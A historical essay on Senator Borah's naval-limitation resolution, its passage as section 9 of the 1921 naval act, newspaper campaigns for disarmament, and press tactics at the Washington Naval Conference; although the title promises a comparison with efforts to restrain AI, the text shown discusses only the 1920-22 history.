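# Disarmament movements and public pressure behind the Washington Naval Conference, compared with the public constituency for restraining AI

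## Senator Borah's resolution and its course through Congress

The Washington Naval Conference met from November 1921 to February 1922, and there the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. On 14 December 1920, eleven months before it opened and near the end of Woodrow Wilson's presidency, William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, introduced a resolution on naval building. It was a joint resolution, so it needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. It called for the president to seek an agreement with Britain and Japan under which the three governments would cut their naval building by 50 percent for five years. Borah said such an offer would show whether the other two powers meant what they said about reducing armaments. The Senate referred the resolution to its Committee on Foreign Relations without debate, according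 to the next morning's Raleigh *News and Observer* (DigitalNC 1920).

On the American side, the halving would have applied mainly to the program that Congress had authorized in 1916, which consisted of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Naval officers called both types capital ships. The yards had not yet finished any of the sixteen.

Josephus Daniels, Wilson's Secretary of the Navy, appeared before the House naval committee that same day. He had come to ask for money, and his remarks answered a rumor that London and Tokyo would propose a five-year "naval holiday" more directly than they answered Borah. They served as the government's reply all the same. The country could not afford such a holiday, he said, and to join "any two or three nations" in suspending or curtailing construction would be a blunder, almost a crime, because it would make the other nations suspicious. He wanted a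 world agreement or none. Until one came, Congress should hurry the 1916 program along and add a new three-year program of 88 ships. (The phrase hardened as it travelled. By the time it reached New Zealand it had become a blunder worse than a crime, in the Northern Advocate's *Worse Than a Crime* (1920), and The Harvard Crimson used much the same version in an editorial of 16 December that preferred Borah's half-cut to the $600 million it said Daniels wanted.)

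Admiral Robert Coontz, the chief of naval operations, gave the committee figures that showed why Daniels thought a building holiday was a bad deal. If all building stopped that day, Britain would have more than 860,000 tons of capital ships and the United States 468,000. The Americans meant to close that gap with their unfinished ships. Borah proposed halving construction, not stopping it, but an equal percentage cut falls hardest on the country building most, and Britain, which already had a large fleet, was building almost no capital ships at the end of 1920. Borah's December text set a figure before anyone had worked out how it would affect the balance among the three fleets, and the version that became law left it out.

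Borah returned to the subject on 27 January 1921 with a speech about cost, which the New Zealand Times' *Disarmament* (1921) summarized from a cable. He told the Senate that the country could either seek an international agreement or build a navy able to defend it against any possible group of enemies. Finishing the capital ships alone would cost $640 million, which he called prohibitive. He wanted the country to decide what sort of navy it needed, especially which types of ship, before it spent the money.

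The question about types was still unsettled in 1921, and the Navy Department itself was examining it. In June the new Secretary of the Navy, Edwin Denby, invited senators, ten to a trip, to watch aircraft and gunfire destroy former German vessels, including the battleship *Ostfriesland*; his letter is in the Congressional Record (1921), the printed transcript of debates, for 13 June. Bombers sank the *Ostfriesland* on 21 July, nine days after Borah's request had become law and too late to help him. But the doubt about battleships had already let him argue that $640 million might be spent on the wrong ships, an argument that a senator with no interest in disarmament could accept.

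Warren Harding, the president-elect, published an article on the navy in the same week as Borah's speech. He wrote that he would like to reduce armaments, but that the country must maintain its navy as long as it needed defending. He had said something similar at Norfolk in December, and Daniels, a Democrat, had quoted him with approval. The outgoing and incoming administrations therefore agreed in opposing Borah.

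### Two naval bills

The House passed the navy's annual appropriations bill in mid-February. It voted down an amendment and kept the funds for the 1916 program. The Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1921) reported that the completed program would make the American navy larger than Britain's. The Senate did not pass the bill before the Sixty-sixth Congress ended on 4 March, so the bill expired. In June, Senator Francis Warren of Wyoming told the Senate that bills of this sort should have passed in the old Congress and that two had failed to do so in time, according to the Congressional Record.

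The failure gave Borah a second chance. Harding called a new Congress into special session in April, and it had to vote again on the navy's funding for the financial year beginning 1 July. Meanwhile, the idea had gained support outside Congress. Newspapers had taken it up over the winter, and women's organizations had held mass meetings for disarmament in March.

The new bill, H.R. 4803, reached the Senate on 29 April, according to that day's Congressional Record (1921). By then Borah's proposal had changed, and Congress would authorize the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference in Washington. The version that finally passed kept the five-year period from December but dropped the 50 percent figure, leaving the three governments to agree on the size of the yearly reduction.

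On 4 May the Senate's naval committee rejected the proposal. JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021), a blog's digest of that day's press, reports that the committee was "guided by the expressed wishes" of Harding. Any senator could still offer the same proposal from the floor and hold up the rest of the bill. By 16 May the Senate had not voted on a single provision. Borah and William King, a Democrat from Utah, were leading the attack and gaining supporters, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Vote Blocked* (1921). Speaking about manpower that day, Borah complimented the British on their seamanship and pointed out that the American navy apparently needed 20,000 more men than theirs did, although Britain had possessions all over the world to look after.

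Borah lost on manpower on 24 May, when the Senate voted 45 to 23 to keep the navy at 120,000 men, in a bill now totaling nearly $500 million. Supporters of a "great navy" hailed the result as a victory, according to JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021), which draws on the New York *Tribune*. The next day the Senate adopted Borah's amendment, by a vote that histories usually give as 74 to 0.

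The Senate majority wanted a big navy and got it, so it is hard to read those two votes as a change of mind about ships. After that, the majority gave up nothing by accepting the conference request, and accepting it removed the best reason Borah's group had for further obstruction. Senators could also tell themselves that a president who already had a large naval program would bargain better. This account is an inference from the order of the votes. If it is roughly right, the Senate's unanimity better reflects how few senators were willing to vote on the record against asking for a conference than how many shared Borah's purpose.

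### The House, the substitute and the letter to Mondell

The president's allies had firmer control of the House. On 27 May House leaders promised the amendment "unyielding opposition", and Frank Mondell of Wyoming, the Republican majority leader, confirmed after talking to Harding that the president opposed it, according to JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021). The Senate had defeated two other disarmament amendments to the same bill.

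The leaders offered a different text rather than trying to defeat the idea of a conference outright. On 6 June the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported a joint resolution, as a substitute for Borah's, that endorsed Harding's declared purpose of calling an international conference to limit armaments. Utah Digital Newspapers' *Joint Resolution Reported to House Displaces Borah Amendment* reports that every Republican on the committee voted for the substitute, while the Democrats opposed it or answered only "present". The committee rejected a rival version from Henry Flood of Virginia, the senior Democrat, who wanted the president to invite all nations to a disarmament convention and Congress to appropriate money for it.

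The House and Senate had passed different naval bills, and a small group of conferees from each chamber had to reconcile them. The Republican substitute, a House resolution in the president's favor, would give the House conferees a position to defend when the senators brought up Borah's amendment. It also returned the initiative to Harding. Congress would be applauding him for something he already meant to do, at a time of his choosing, rather than asking him to act, as Borah's text did.

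Harding seemed unlikely to call a conference soon. On 20 June the Washington correspondent of the London *Times* reported that the administration did not think the time was right for one, in a report reprinted as Papers Past's *Limitation of Armaments*. Three days later a committee of clergy brought Harding a petition. The Star (Christchurch)'s *Harding and Disarmament* (1921) reported that he told them he favored the principle but could not move quickly, and that American steps would depend on the attitude of other governments.

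Within about a week Harding had given way on the wording. He wrote to Mondell asking for Congress to express support for limiting armaments through international agreement. In the version of the letter that reached New Zealand, in Papers Past's *Disarmament*, he was "vastly more concerned over the favourable attitude of Congress" than about the form its statement took. Harding accepted Borah's text without praising it. Mondell, who had spent a month telling colleagues that the president opposed the amendment, could now tell them that he did not object to it.

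The House adopted the amendment at once, by 330 votes to 4 according to the Auckland Star's *Armaments Limitation* (1921) and by 332 to 4 according to other accounts. The date is also slightly uncertain. Later accounts usually place the vote on 29 June, and the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the Sixty-Seventh Congress* (1921) shows the House working through the Senate's amendments one at a time that day, with the twenty-first pending when it met. The Star's cable, which was delayed in transmission, is datelined 30 June and places the vote "this afternoon".

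Another roll call on the same bill helps put the number in context. Voteview's *67th Congress > House > Vote 56* records that on 29 June the House voted 201 to 123 to accept a Senate amendment creating a Bureau of Aeronautics in the Navy. Members did divide over this bill when a question had drawbacks or constituencies on both sides. After the letter, Republicans could vote for the Borah amendment without opposing their president, and Democrats had no reason to vote against a conference that their party had recently wanted to enlarge.

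The Senate accepted the conference report on the whole bill by 43 to 7 on 6 July, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*. The bill became law on 12 July, with Borah's request as section 9.

### Why Borah attached the request to a money bill

A free-standing resolution of this kind can easily fail because it stays in committee unless the leaders want a vote. Borah's December resolution had failed this way in the previous Congress. An amendment to the naval appropriation is harder to block because it is attached to money the government needs. The president cannot veto one section of a bill, so Harding had to either accept Borah's request or reject the navy's funding along with it.

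Refusal was riskier because the navy had entered a new financial year on 1 July with no appropriation in law, and a long dispute between the chambers over section 9 would have prolonged that gap. A measure of 11 July backdated appropriations to 1 July and ratified the obligations incurred in between. It appears immediately before the naval act in the statute book, and a marginal note in the U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service* (1921) refers back to it.

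House procedure also made the amendment awkward for the leadership. Under a rule amended in June 1920, House conferees could not accept a Senate amendment that added new legislation to a spending bill unless the House first authorized them in a separate vote on that amendment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendar 69th Congress* gives the text. The rule was meant to protect the House against the Senate's additions, and it usually did. But if the Senate would not drop this amendment, the conferees could not settle the matter in private, and every member would eventually face a roll-call vote on whether the president should invite Britain and Japan to discuss building fewer ships. Mondell could ask his party to vote no, or find a way for it to vote yes.

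The law authorized and requested a conference but did not oblige Harding to hold one. It set no date or penalty, and funding for the ships did not depend on whether he sent invitations. Congress had made a similar request in the naval act of 1916, asking the president to call a disarmament conference once the war in Europe ended, but Wilson never called one under that act.

Borah's later attempts show the limits of such amendments more plainly. In December 1922 he tried to attach to another naval bill a request for an international conference on economic conditions and armaments. In *Letter to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge*, Harding (1922) wrote that he knew "of no prohibition against such an expression" but thought it undesirable because it would give false impressions in Europe and worse ones at home. Hiram Johnson of California, Borah's ally in the fight over the Versailles treaty, told the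 Senate that he hoped the proposal would fail, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *President Plans Way to Aid Europe*. A narrower request succeeded in January 1923, when Harding signed a naval bill in which Congress suggested another conference to limit submarines, aircraft and auxiliary ships, as Papers Past's *The World's Navies* reported. No such conference met until 1927, four years after Harding's death. An amendment to a money bill could get a request past a hostile committee and onto the president's desk, and it could make members vote in public, but it could not make the president call a conference.

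The State Department sent its first inquiries to the other powers on 8 July 1921, two days after the Senate finished with the bill and four days before Harding signed it. Historians disagree about whether the resolution prompted him to act, and a section below covers that dispute.

### An opponent of the League at the head of the campaign

Borah spent 1919 and 1920 working to keep the United States out of the League of Nations, the permanent body created by the Versailles treaty. He was one of the "irreconcilables", the senators who opposed the treaty on any terms. He also tried to stiffen the reservations that other senators wanted to attach to it. In November 1919 he moved to require the four principal Allied powers to act on those reservations, and lost by 25 to 63 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 68*). It seems odd at first that he then proposed the next large international agreement.

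Borah's proposal was nevertheless consistent with his objection to the League, which was that it would permanently bind the United States to act in quarrels it could not foresee. The proposed naval building agreement would involve three named governments and cover one subject for five years. It would create no council and no duty to defend anybody, and each government could see for itself whether the others were laying down ships. Borah could also defend the agreement as a way to save money.

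Borah was lucky in his timing. The same front page that reported his resolution in December 1920 carried a dispatch from Geneva, where the League's assembly had just decided that the first steps toward disarmament must be cautious and slow. George Barnes, a British labor leader, complained to the delegates of too much quibble and too little pluck. Others blamed the absence of powerful armed nations from the League, most obviously the United States. The League could not move without the United States, which was not going to join. Two days later, the Harvard Crimson wrote that the country was ready to do business on naval disarmament, League or no League. Americans who had voted for the League and lost could back Borah's plan as the best option left, while the League's opponents could back it as proof that they had never been against peace.

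Although Daniels had served under Wilson and supported the League, he made the irreconcilables' argument when he warned against an "alliance" with two or three nations. Fifteen months later, Borah used the same word against the treaties of the Washington conference.

### Disarmament first, or settlement first

By September 1921 the invitations had gone out, and the agenda included political disputes in the Pacific as well as ships. Borah disliked the broader agenda and explained why in an article addressed largely to businessmen, which Teaching American History reprints in abridged form.

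Borah began with taxes. He argued that defeat had freed German labor for useful work by taking away Germany's army and navy, while the victors were "burying their people" under the cost of their own arms. Business would not revive until taxes fell, he said, and taxes could not fall until the government spent less on armaments. His claim that the United States alone was spending as much on its army and navy as the entire reparation claims against Germany holds up only if he meant a single year's payment. The Allies had fixed those claims that spring at 132 billion gold marks, more than $30 billion, and American military spending was well under a tenth of that.

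Borah then argued that the naval powers should reduce their fleets before settling their disputes. Only three nations were then building great navies. If they had to resolve every difference before they stopped, he wrote, they would never disarm, because nations will always differ. He was answering William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, who had said that the powers must first settle every Pacific question. Borah took this as a covert threat to negotiate with force in reserve in case Hughes disliked the outcome. He also argued that arms were themselves a cause of war, and that after twenty years of naval rivalry between the United States and Japan, any barren rock in the Pacific might start one. If the powers cut their fleets to what defense required, he argued, their disputes would be easier to settle, in front of a public opinion that no government could defy for long.

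The diplomatic record of that summer, summarized in the State Department's *List of Papers*, gives Borah some support. On 13 July Japan answered that it would welcome an invitation to discuss armaments, but it hesitated over Far Eastern problems and asked about the nature and scope of the discussion. It accepted the wider conference on 26 July, but only on the understanding that the powers would adjust the agenda beforehand. The British wanted to settle the Pacific questions in advance at a meeting in London. When Washington refused, they suggested Bar Harbor, Maine, but Washington refused again and they dropped the idea at the start of August. An invitation to discuss only ships would have been simpler to accept. Borah's complaint about hammers and anvils outside the conference room also had a basis, because early in August the British voted money for a larger navy after Winston Churchill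 had urged the House of Commons to be adequately strong before the talks.

At the conference's opening session on 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes presented a detailed plan for limiting naval armament, before the delegates had settled anything about the Pacific. The U.S. Senate's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) prints the plan together with the speeches. Borah was right, at least, that the powers could begin with fleets while their other disputes remained unsettled.

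The powers could not reach a naval agreement by negotiating over ships alone. The size of a navy depends on whom it may have to fight, and in 1921 Britain and Japan were allies. Borah had said in January that without an agreement the country would need a navy fit to meet any possible group of enemies, and an American planner who took that seriously had to plan against two fleets combined. The Four-Power Treaty of 13 December replaced the alliance. In it, the United States, Britain, Japan and France agreed to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult over them. Two days later Japan accepted its lower limit on capital ships in return for an American and British promise to build no new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. That promise concerned war plans and bases, the kind of subject Borah wanted to leave until afterwards, but Japan would probably not have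 signed the naval treaty without it.

The limits on capital ships held until the end of 1936. They lapsed because Japan had given notice two years earlier, after its conquest of Manchuria had wrecked the political side of the Washington settlement. Having fewer battleships had not made the quarrel over Manchuria easier to settle. But the limits had lasted nearly fifteen years, and William Hughes's rule that every question be settled first would have meant no limits at all.

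### Three powers or five

Congress and the president had asked for different conferences.

| Text | Powers | Subject | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borah's resolution, December 1920 | United States, Britain, Japan | Naval building | Half, for five years |
| House committee's substitute, June 1921 | An international conference, powers not named | Armaments | None stated |
| Section 9 of the naval act, July 1921 | United States, Britain, Japan | Naval spending and building | Yearly for five years, extent to be agreed |
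| Harding's invitation, August 1921 | United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, with China and later others for the Pacific questions | All armaments, navies first; new weapons; Pacific and Far Eastern questions | None stated |

Harding's version was wider in each respect, and the additions had different origins. France and Italy were included from the first telegrams of 8 July, which were inquiries about "limitation of armament" in general. The idea of a five-power conference was already in circulation. A church in Macon, Georgia, had voted on 5 June for a disarmament conference of "the five great nations", and the Congressional Record lists its resolution among the petitions for 29 June. Charles Evans Hughes was still uncertain of the scope on 9 July, when he asked Harding whether the conference should be limited to navies.

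The Pacific questions came from a British proposal for a conference on the Far East, which the ambassador in London cabled to Washington on the day the American inquiry went out. He pressed for an immediate answer because the British government faced a question in the House of Commons. Washington merged the proposal with its own. On 11 August it invited China to the Pacific discussions, and on 4 October it invited Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands. Spain also asked to attend, but the State Department refused.

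Harding justified this breadth in the formal invitation of 11 August, part of which the American Presidency Project reproduces. He wrote that naval armament might naturally come first, but he thought it best "not to exclude questions pertaining to other armament", and the powers might also want to control new means of warfare. He added that there was little hope of reducing armaments unless the desire for peace led to a practical effort to remove the causes of misunderstanding. Borah's September article reads very much like a reply to that statement.

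The conference's results were closer to section 9 than the invitation would suggest. The conference did nothing to reduce armies, because France would not give up its own without a security guarantee. The Five-Power Treaty limited capital ships and aircraft carriers and stopped most new construction of capital ships for ten years. This was a longer pause than Borah had asked for, and the cut was far deeper than half. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers or submarines, which is why Congress was asking for another conference within a year. Harding's wider agenda did add the political treaties, and Borah could not accept the most important of them.

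### Borah against the Four-Power Treaty

The Four-Power Treaty had four short articles, and the dispute was over the second. It said that if the aggressive action of any other power threatened the signatories' Pacific islands, they would communicate with one another about the most efficient measures to take, "jointly or separately". The treaty's defenders pointed out that this was only a promise to talk, but Borah and his allies called it an alliance. They argued that a country that had promised to work out measures with three others would have a moral duty to help carry them out, and the United States had refused to join the League to avoid such a duty. Borah had asked for an agreement to build fewer ships. He got one, but with it came a compact among four armed powers that looked to him like the old Anglo-Japanese alliance with two new members.

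The Senate responded to this worry by attaching a reservation to its approval, under which the United States understood the treaty to contain no commitment to armed force, no alliance, and no obligation to join in any defense. It approved the treaty on 24 March 1922 by 67 votes to 27, four more than the 63 needed for two thirds of the senators voting. Most of the 27 were Democrats. Borah was one of four Republicans who voted against the treaty, along with Hiram Johnson, Robert La Follette of Wisconsin and Joseph France of Maryland.

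The naval treaty had no such difficulty. The Senate debated it in open session, where the Congressional Record (1922) lists Borah among those answering the roll, and approved it on 29 March, the date given in the notes to the treaty text at ibiblio. The vote was 74 to 1, with Senator France opposed. The next day the Senate approved the nine-power treaty on China by 66 to 0, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 295*, though that treaty was as political as the one that had nearly failed. Those who voted no on 24 March objected to a clause that might one day oblige the country to act, not to settling Far Eastern questions alongside naval ones, and they would have objected whatever the order of business.

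## Newspapers as campaigners and as instruments of government

Borah could keep his proposal alive in the Senate, but he needed newspapers to spread it more widely. The newspaper most closely associated with the campaign was the New York *World*, a Democratic-leaning morning daily owned by Joseph Pulitzer's sons. Its circulation rose from about 346,000 in 1918 to 382,000 in 1922, according to The Nation's profile *The New York World*.

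The *World*'s campaign apparently grew out of a dispute between two newspaper owners over which navies might ever combine against the United States, according to *Disarmament Problems* (1921), an editorial in New Zealand's *Daily News*. The two were Josephus Daniels, who owned the Raleigh *News & Observer* and ran the Navy Department, and Lord Northcliffe, who owned the London *Times* and the *Daily Mail*. *New Era*, a London cable of 29 December 1920, reported Northcliffe's view that Britain and its dominions would under no circumstances fight America on Japan's behalf. But he could not bind the British government, which was still Japan's ally.

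The *World* printed statements it had collected from well-known people, and other papers and the cable services spread them. On 6 January 1921 it published a letter from Jane Addams, the Chicago social reformer, which the New Orleans *States* also carried. In *Jane Addams to the Editor of the New York World* (1921), she argued that nations close to bankruptcy had to choose between feeding a million undernourished children and keeping up large armed forces. She thought campaigners should make full use of the revulsion against war while it lasted.

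Nine days later the paper had an exclusive statement from Edward Millen, an Australian senator then in London. He wanted a naval holiday or some reduction in armaments, but admitted that an agreement would be hard to reach. According to *American Items*, he said the most useful step for the moment was to create public sentiment in favor of an understanding, which would sooner or later lead those in authority to find the means. A second cable, *An Australian's View*, also describes the *World* as "conducting a disarmament campaign", so the campaign itself was by then being reported on the other side of the world.

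Harding, the best-known contributor, told the *World* that he had never thought the United States should enter a naval race. He wanted a navy "ample to protect our own growing merchant marine" and to defend the coasts, and he looked forward to real disarmament in the distant future. None of this committed him to anything, and he went on to oppose Borah's amendment until late June. Politicians risked little by giving a newspaper this kind of statement, though an editor could later quote it back to them.

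Later accounts also credit the *World* with polling legislators and winning endorsements from American generals. The cables and reprints are not enough to settle whether it did, because they contain individual statements, usually shortened, but no count of members of Congress.

### Support from London and opposition at home

On December 28 several British newspapers ran leading articles urging the three naval powers to stop building because the world was too poor to pay for it, according to the Lyttelton Times' *Naval Competition* (1920). *Borah Favors Plan to Avoid Naval Contest*, from a Utah paper, attributes this to anxiety about the new American program. Londoners assumed that if the United States built a big navy, Britain would have to do the same. Their enthusiasm for a halt was probably sincere, but it also suited a country that could not afford the race.

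American readers could discount it for that reason, and the big-navy side encouraged them to. The naval commandant in New York, whose remarks the Daily News editorial attacks, claimed that other governments had run out of money and wanted the United States to stop only for that reason. In February Philip Gibbs, a British journalist well known for his war reporting, more or less confirmed the part about money. According to *Naval Holiday*, he told the Senate's naval committee that England could not pay for a race and did not regard the American navy as a menace. The committee was about to report against Borah's proposal anyway.

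Some American papers questioned pride in the navy instead. The Dominion's *Limiting Naval Armaments* (1920) quotes an unnamed one, which conceded that there was "a certain pride and vainglory" in having the greatest navy in the world. But it added that the pride would fade if the Americans had pulled ahead only because Britain had stopped building ships and turned to aircraft.

Daniels's own paper put his case on its front page on 13 December, the day before Borah acted. The News & Observer's *Daniels Says U.S. Must Join League or Increase Navy* (1920) reported his view that the existing navy would be adequate if the United States joined the League of Nations, but that otherwise the country needed another three-year building program. He also wanted facilities in Hawaii for a fleet of a thousand vessels. His argument was for the League as much as for battleships, and it became much weaker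 once voters had elected Harding and the League was out of reach.

Much louder opposition came in the autumn from William Randolph Hearst's newspapers and the *Army and Navy Journal*, a weekly for officers. The digitized reports for the months before July 1921 contain far more about the campaign than about the resistance to it, and they cannot show how the American press as a whole was divided.

*A Word About The World*, a promotional booklet the New York *World* published in about 1922, says that the paper first gave voice to the demand and that the powers were "summoned to a Disarmament Conference" because of the conviction it had roused. The claim to have been first is hard to accept, since Borah's resolution and the Harvard Crimson's editorial supporting it both came before any dated evidence of the *World*'s campaign. The Nation's profile of the *World*, written within a year of the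 conference by an admirer of its liberal editorials, lists many of the paper's past fights but does not mention disarmament. It complains that the *World* seldom followed an argument through, and gives the example of a full-page editorial in December 1920 that called for a new system of government and attracted almost no notice. The omission of disarmament is weak evidence, since a profile can leave things out, but it suggests that readers in 1922 did not automatically connect the conference with the *World*.

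### Harding, Hughes and the reporters

Once the government had sent the invitations, it began its own press campaign. *Reporting the Battle for Peace* (Raza, 2022) gives the fullest account. It is an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, but it draws on Hughes's papers, the records of the delegation's citizen advisers and the diary of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy. It mainly covers large East Coast dailies.

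Harding had owned and edited a newspaper in Marion, Ohio. He and Hughes had also watched Woodrow Wilson keep reporters at a distance in Paris in 1919 and then lose the Versailles treaty in the Senate. They wanted to win public support before they had a treaty to defend, and they wanted to take the disarmament issue away from Borah. Roosevelt and Hughes were exchanging letters about publicity by mid-September, two months before the conference met.

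Reporters had much better access in Washington than at earlier peace talks. At Portsmouth in 1905 they had waited in a hotel for one communiqué a day. In Paris a limited number of them watched the full sessions from an adjoining room, mostly standing. In Washington seven of the 59 official sessions were open to large numbers of reporters, and officials handed out transcripts of the other large sessions soon after they ended. The small meetings where delegates did much of the bargaining stayed closed.

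The *Army and Navy Journal*'s correspondent complained in January 1922 that Hughes met most of the press only when something important had happened and then gave out dry facts, while foreign delegates held press conferences every day. The *Journal* disliked the conference's direction, but its complaint is consistent with how Hughes described his job. Thanking a group of journalists for a gift that March, he said his hardest task had been to keep in proper contact with public opinion without causing suspicion or giving away secrets.

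The *World* hired the English novelist H. G. Wells to report on the conference. The *Nation* also reports this, and adds that the *World* and the Baltimore *Sun* both gave distinguished writers from many countries a great deal of space to cover the proceedings.

### The opening session

The conference opened on Saturday, 12 November 1921, in Memorial Continental Hall. Nearly all of Congress had seats. Harding spoke about the evils of war, and the audience expected Hughes to follow with a polite welcome. Hughes instead began with a history of failed attempts to limit arms. He then proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of their existing ones, which he listed by name.

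Raza's total of 48 ships and nearly a million tons is too low. In the Senate's printing of his speech, Hughes proposed scrapping 66 ships, finished or under construction, totaling about 1.88 million tons. The American share was the largest, at 30 ships. After the cuts, the United States and Britain could each replace capital ships up to a total of 500,000 tons, and Japan up to 300,000.

So many reporters compared the speech to a bombshell that one magazine complained about the word. American Heritage's *1921 Seventy-five Years Ago*, a much later popular account, also describes the surprise it caused. Several Washington correspondents presented the speech as peculiarly American diplomacy. Arthur Sears Henning of the *Chicago Tribune* wrote that "shirt sleeve diplomacy" had triumphed over old-world concealment and that America was sacrificing more than anyone else. When Hughes finished, members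 of Congress shouted for the other delegations to reply. Ida Tarbell's *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* (1922), an eyewitness book that Raza draws on, compares the members to a crowd at a ball game calling for Babe Ruth.

Hughes announced the American proposal in a public speech, so newspaper readers in every capital knew which ships the United States had offered to give up. A government that rejected the plan would have to explain why its taxpayers should keep paying for warships. Had the proposal been confidential, Britain and Japan could have bargained for weeks without anyone knowing what they were refusing. According to Roosevelt's diary, Hughes regarded announcing it openly as the only workable way to get the American public behind the administration. The delegation also hoped that opinion abroad would press the other governments to accept.

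Britain and Japan accepted the plan in principle at the second open session, on 15 November, and the newspapers read meanings into the two speeches that Roosevelt knew were not there. This worried him, but it probably helped the American side, because a delegate who later insisted on his reservations would seem to be going back on his word. By the following week, Pickard wrote in *News Review of Current Events*, a column printed in a Utah newspaper, that predictions in Washington had been wrong and that a naval agreement seemed likely without waiting for the Pacific questions to be settled. He credited Hughes's directness on the first day.

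Pickard's column is independent evidence that people thought the speech had changed the conference's prospects. The main evidence for the administration's intentions is still Roosevelt's diary and letters, and because he was involved in the planning, he may well have overrated how much of the result was planned. Pickard was also too hopeful about the Pacific. Publicity made outright refusal politically damaging, but Hughes still had to trade the promise about island fortifications for Japan's signature.

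A few papers did not join the celebration. *The Independent*, a magazine sympathetic to airpower, asked why Hughes had sidestepped aircraft, which its editors thought the strongest weapon. The Communist weekly *The Toiler* called the offer an attack of "astounding kindness" meant to hide American imperialism, and it was the only paper in Raza's survey to mention what would happen to shipyard jobs. Four leading Black newspapers printed only a handful of pieces on the conference in its opening week. A. L. Jackson criticized them for this in the *Chicago Defender*, since the powers were competing largely over territory where nonwhite people lived. In December the *Defender* ran a cartoon titled "A Real Job for the Conference", in which a Black man pleads for help while a lyncher walks on undisturbed.

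### Britain tries the same method

Britain tried the method on the Americans in December. German submarines had nearly forced Britain out of the war, and British ministers faced strong public demand at home to abolish submarines. The British delegates knew that the other four naval powers opposed abolition, but they hoped that a humanitarian appeal to the American public, which remembered the *Lusitania*, would change the American position.

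Hughes's November plan had allowed 90,000 tons of submarines each for the United States and Britain, and 54,000 for Japan. Harding had attached an Advisory Committee of 21 citizens, including four women, to the delegation. It was supposed to represent American opinion, and on 1 December it had adopted a report in favor of keeping submarines under limits. When the British, who had appealed to American opinion, formally proposed abolition in committee on 22 December, Hughes avoided the question at first and then answered by reading the report aloud.

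Constance Drexel of the Philadelphia *Public Ledger* found the weakness in this answer when she reported on 24 December that the advisers had voted on submarines before they began collecting the public's views. Raza checked her claim against the committee's bulletins and found that the committee had received no letters on the subject before 1 December. By late December, letters for abolition far outnumbered letters against it, but there were even more for leaving the matter to the delegates. No other paper that Raza surveyed carried Drexel's story.

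Outside evidence suggests that the committee mattered less than Hughes's use of it implied. In a talk that the U.S. Naval Institute printed, a former member said that the delegation relied on its advisers "only to a small extent". If that is right, the delegation kept submarines for its own reasons and would have done so without the report, which gave the decision a public justification.

The newspapers divided over both the weapon and who spoke for the public.

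| Publication | On abolishing submarines | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Herald* | For | Public opinion would win in the end |
| *The Woman Citizen* (League of Women Voters) | For | The weapon was "satanic", and letters and petitions were against it |
| *Chicago Tribune* | A noble but impractical cause | Citizens should trust the government and its naval experts |
| *Washington Post* | Against | Abolition would strengthen the Royal Navy |
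| *New York American* (Hearst) | Against | A submarine fleet could stop an invasion |
| *Army and Navy Journal* | Against | Submarines could fight humanely and serve American interests |

Several papers disagreed about submarines, but each claimed public support. Hearst's *American* wrote in capitals that the advisers represented every shade of public opinion. Carrie Chapman Catt, the suffrage leader, asked in *The Woman Citizen* how they could know what the public thought. No one could settle the argument, because opinion polling did not yet exist. Hughes had not faced this difficulty in November, when nearly everyone in print wanted the same thing.

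The British also wanted to make their case in an open session, but the other delegations prevented one. Edwin James of the *New York Times* wrote that there was no official explanation for the cancellation. Neither he nor most of his colleagues pursued the matter, though Tarbell condemned the decision. Reporters got the arguments from committee transcripts, but these could not match the effect of the speech Hughes had given in front of Congress and a packed gallery.

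Coverage then shifted attention away from the American delegation. The *Times*, the *Tribune* and the *Public Ledger* all ran headlines about four powers opposing Britain. The United States was one of the four, and the only one whose position American readers had much chance of influencing. Stories that treated the outcome as settled gave those readers little reason to write to anyone.

The British offer also had a weakness that Hughes's did not, because it asked other countries to abandon a cheap weapon that threatened Britain's own battleships and food supply. Hughes had begun by offering to give up more American ships than he asked of any other country. Britain's humanitarian case was serious, but a *Washington Post* editorial pointed out that Britain would gain.

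### France refuses

After the proposal to abolish submarines failed, the delegates argued over tonnage. In mid-December France had accepted a much smaller fleet of capital ships than it wanted, on the understanding that it could build the submarines it wanted. It asked for 90,000 tons of them. Hughes offered a compromise that would have cut the American and British limits to 60,000 tons and left the French roughly where they were. France refused, and on 28 December the delegates admitted that they could not agree. Britain then refused to limit the smaller surface ships that it would need to hunt submarines.

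American reporters immediately turned against France. Louis Seibold of the *Herald* wrote that it had "torpedoed the American plan". *The Independent* blamed "neurotic cynicism" left over from the war, and half a dozen other writers gave similar explanations. On 30 December the *New York Times* criticized its colleagues for judging France too quickly and blaming it for every mishap.

The more useful reports explained that Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, depended on a nationalist parliament that would probably remove him if he accepted Hughes's figure. In November he had praised Hughes's directness and said he hoped to imitate it. A month later American editors could shame him, but they could not remove him from office. Hughes's public method needed an audience that the other government had to answer to. Publicity worked on the British government because British taxpayers wanted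 relief from naval spending. In France it met resistance from a public that felt insulted by the ranking of its navy below Japan's.

The failure also opened the way for stranger explanations. On 27 December Hearst signed a front-page editorial claiming that international bankers, acting for Britain, owned the American delegates and dictated their proposals. The *Army and Navy Journal* warned in January of "oceans of propaganda" from pacifists and foreigners and demanded to know who was paying for it. By 4 February the *Journal* took a calmer view. It said that reporters who had to file every day, without technical knowledge, had simply gone to the people who would talk to them, most of whom were foreign. It advised American officers to start talking to the press.

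The *Journal* also claimed that newspaper support for abolition had forced Hughes to compromise on tonnage. Raza answers that Roosevelt devised the plan. This does not fully refute the claim, because Roosevelt also read the newspapers, but no one has produced a document showing that they influenced him.

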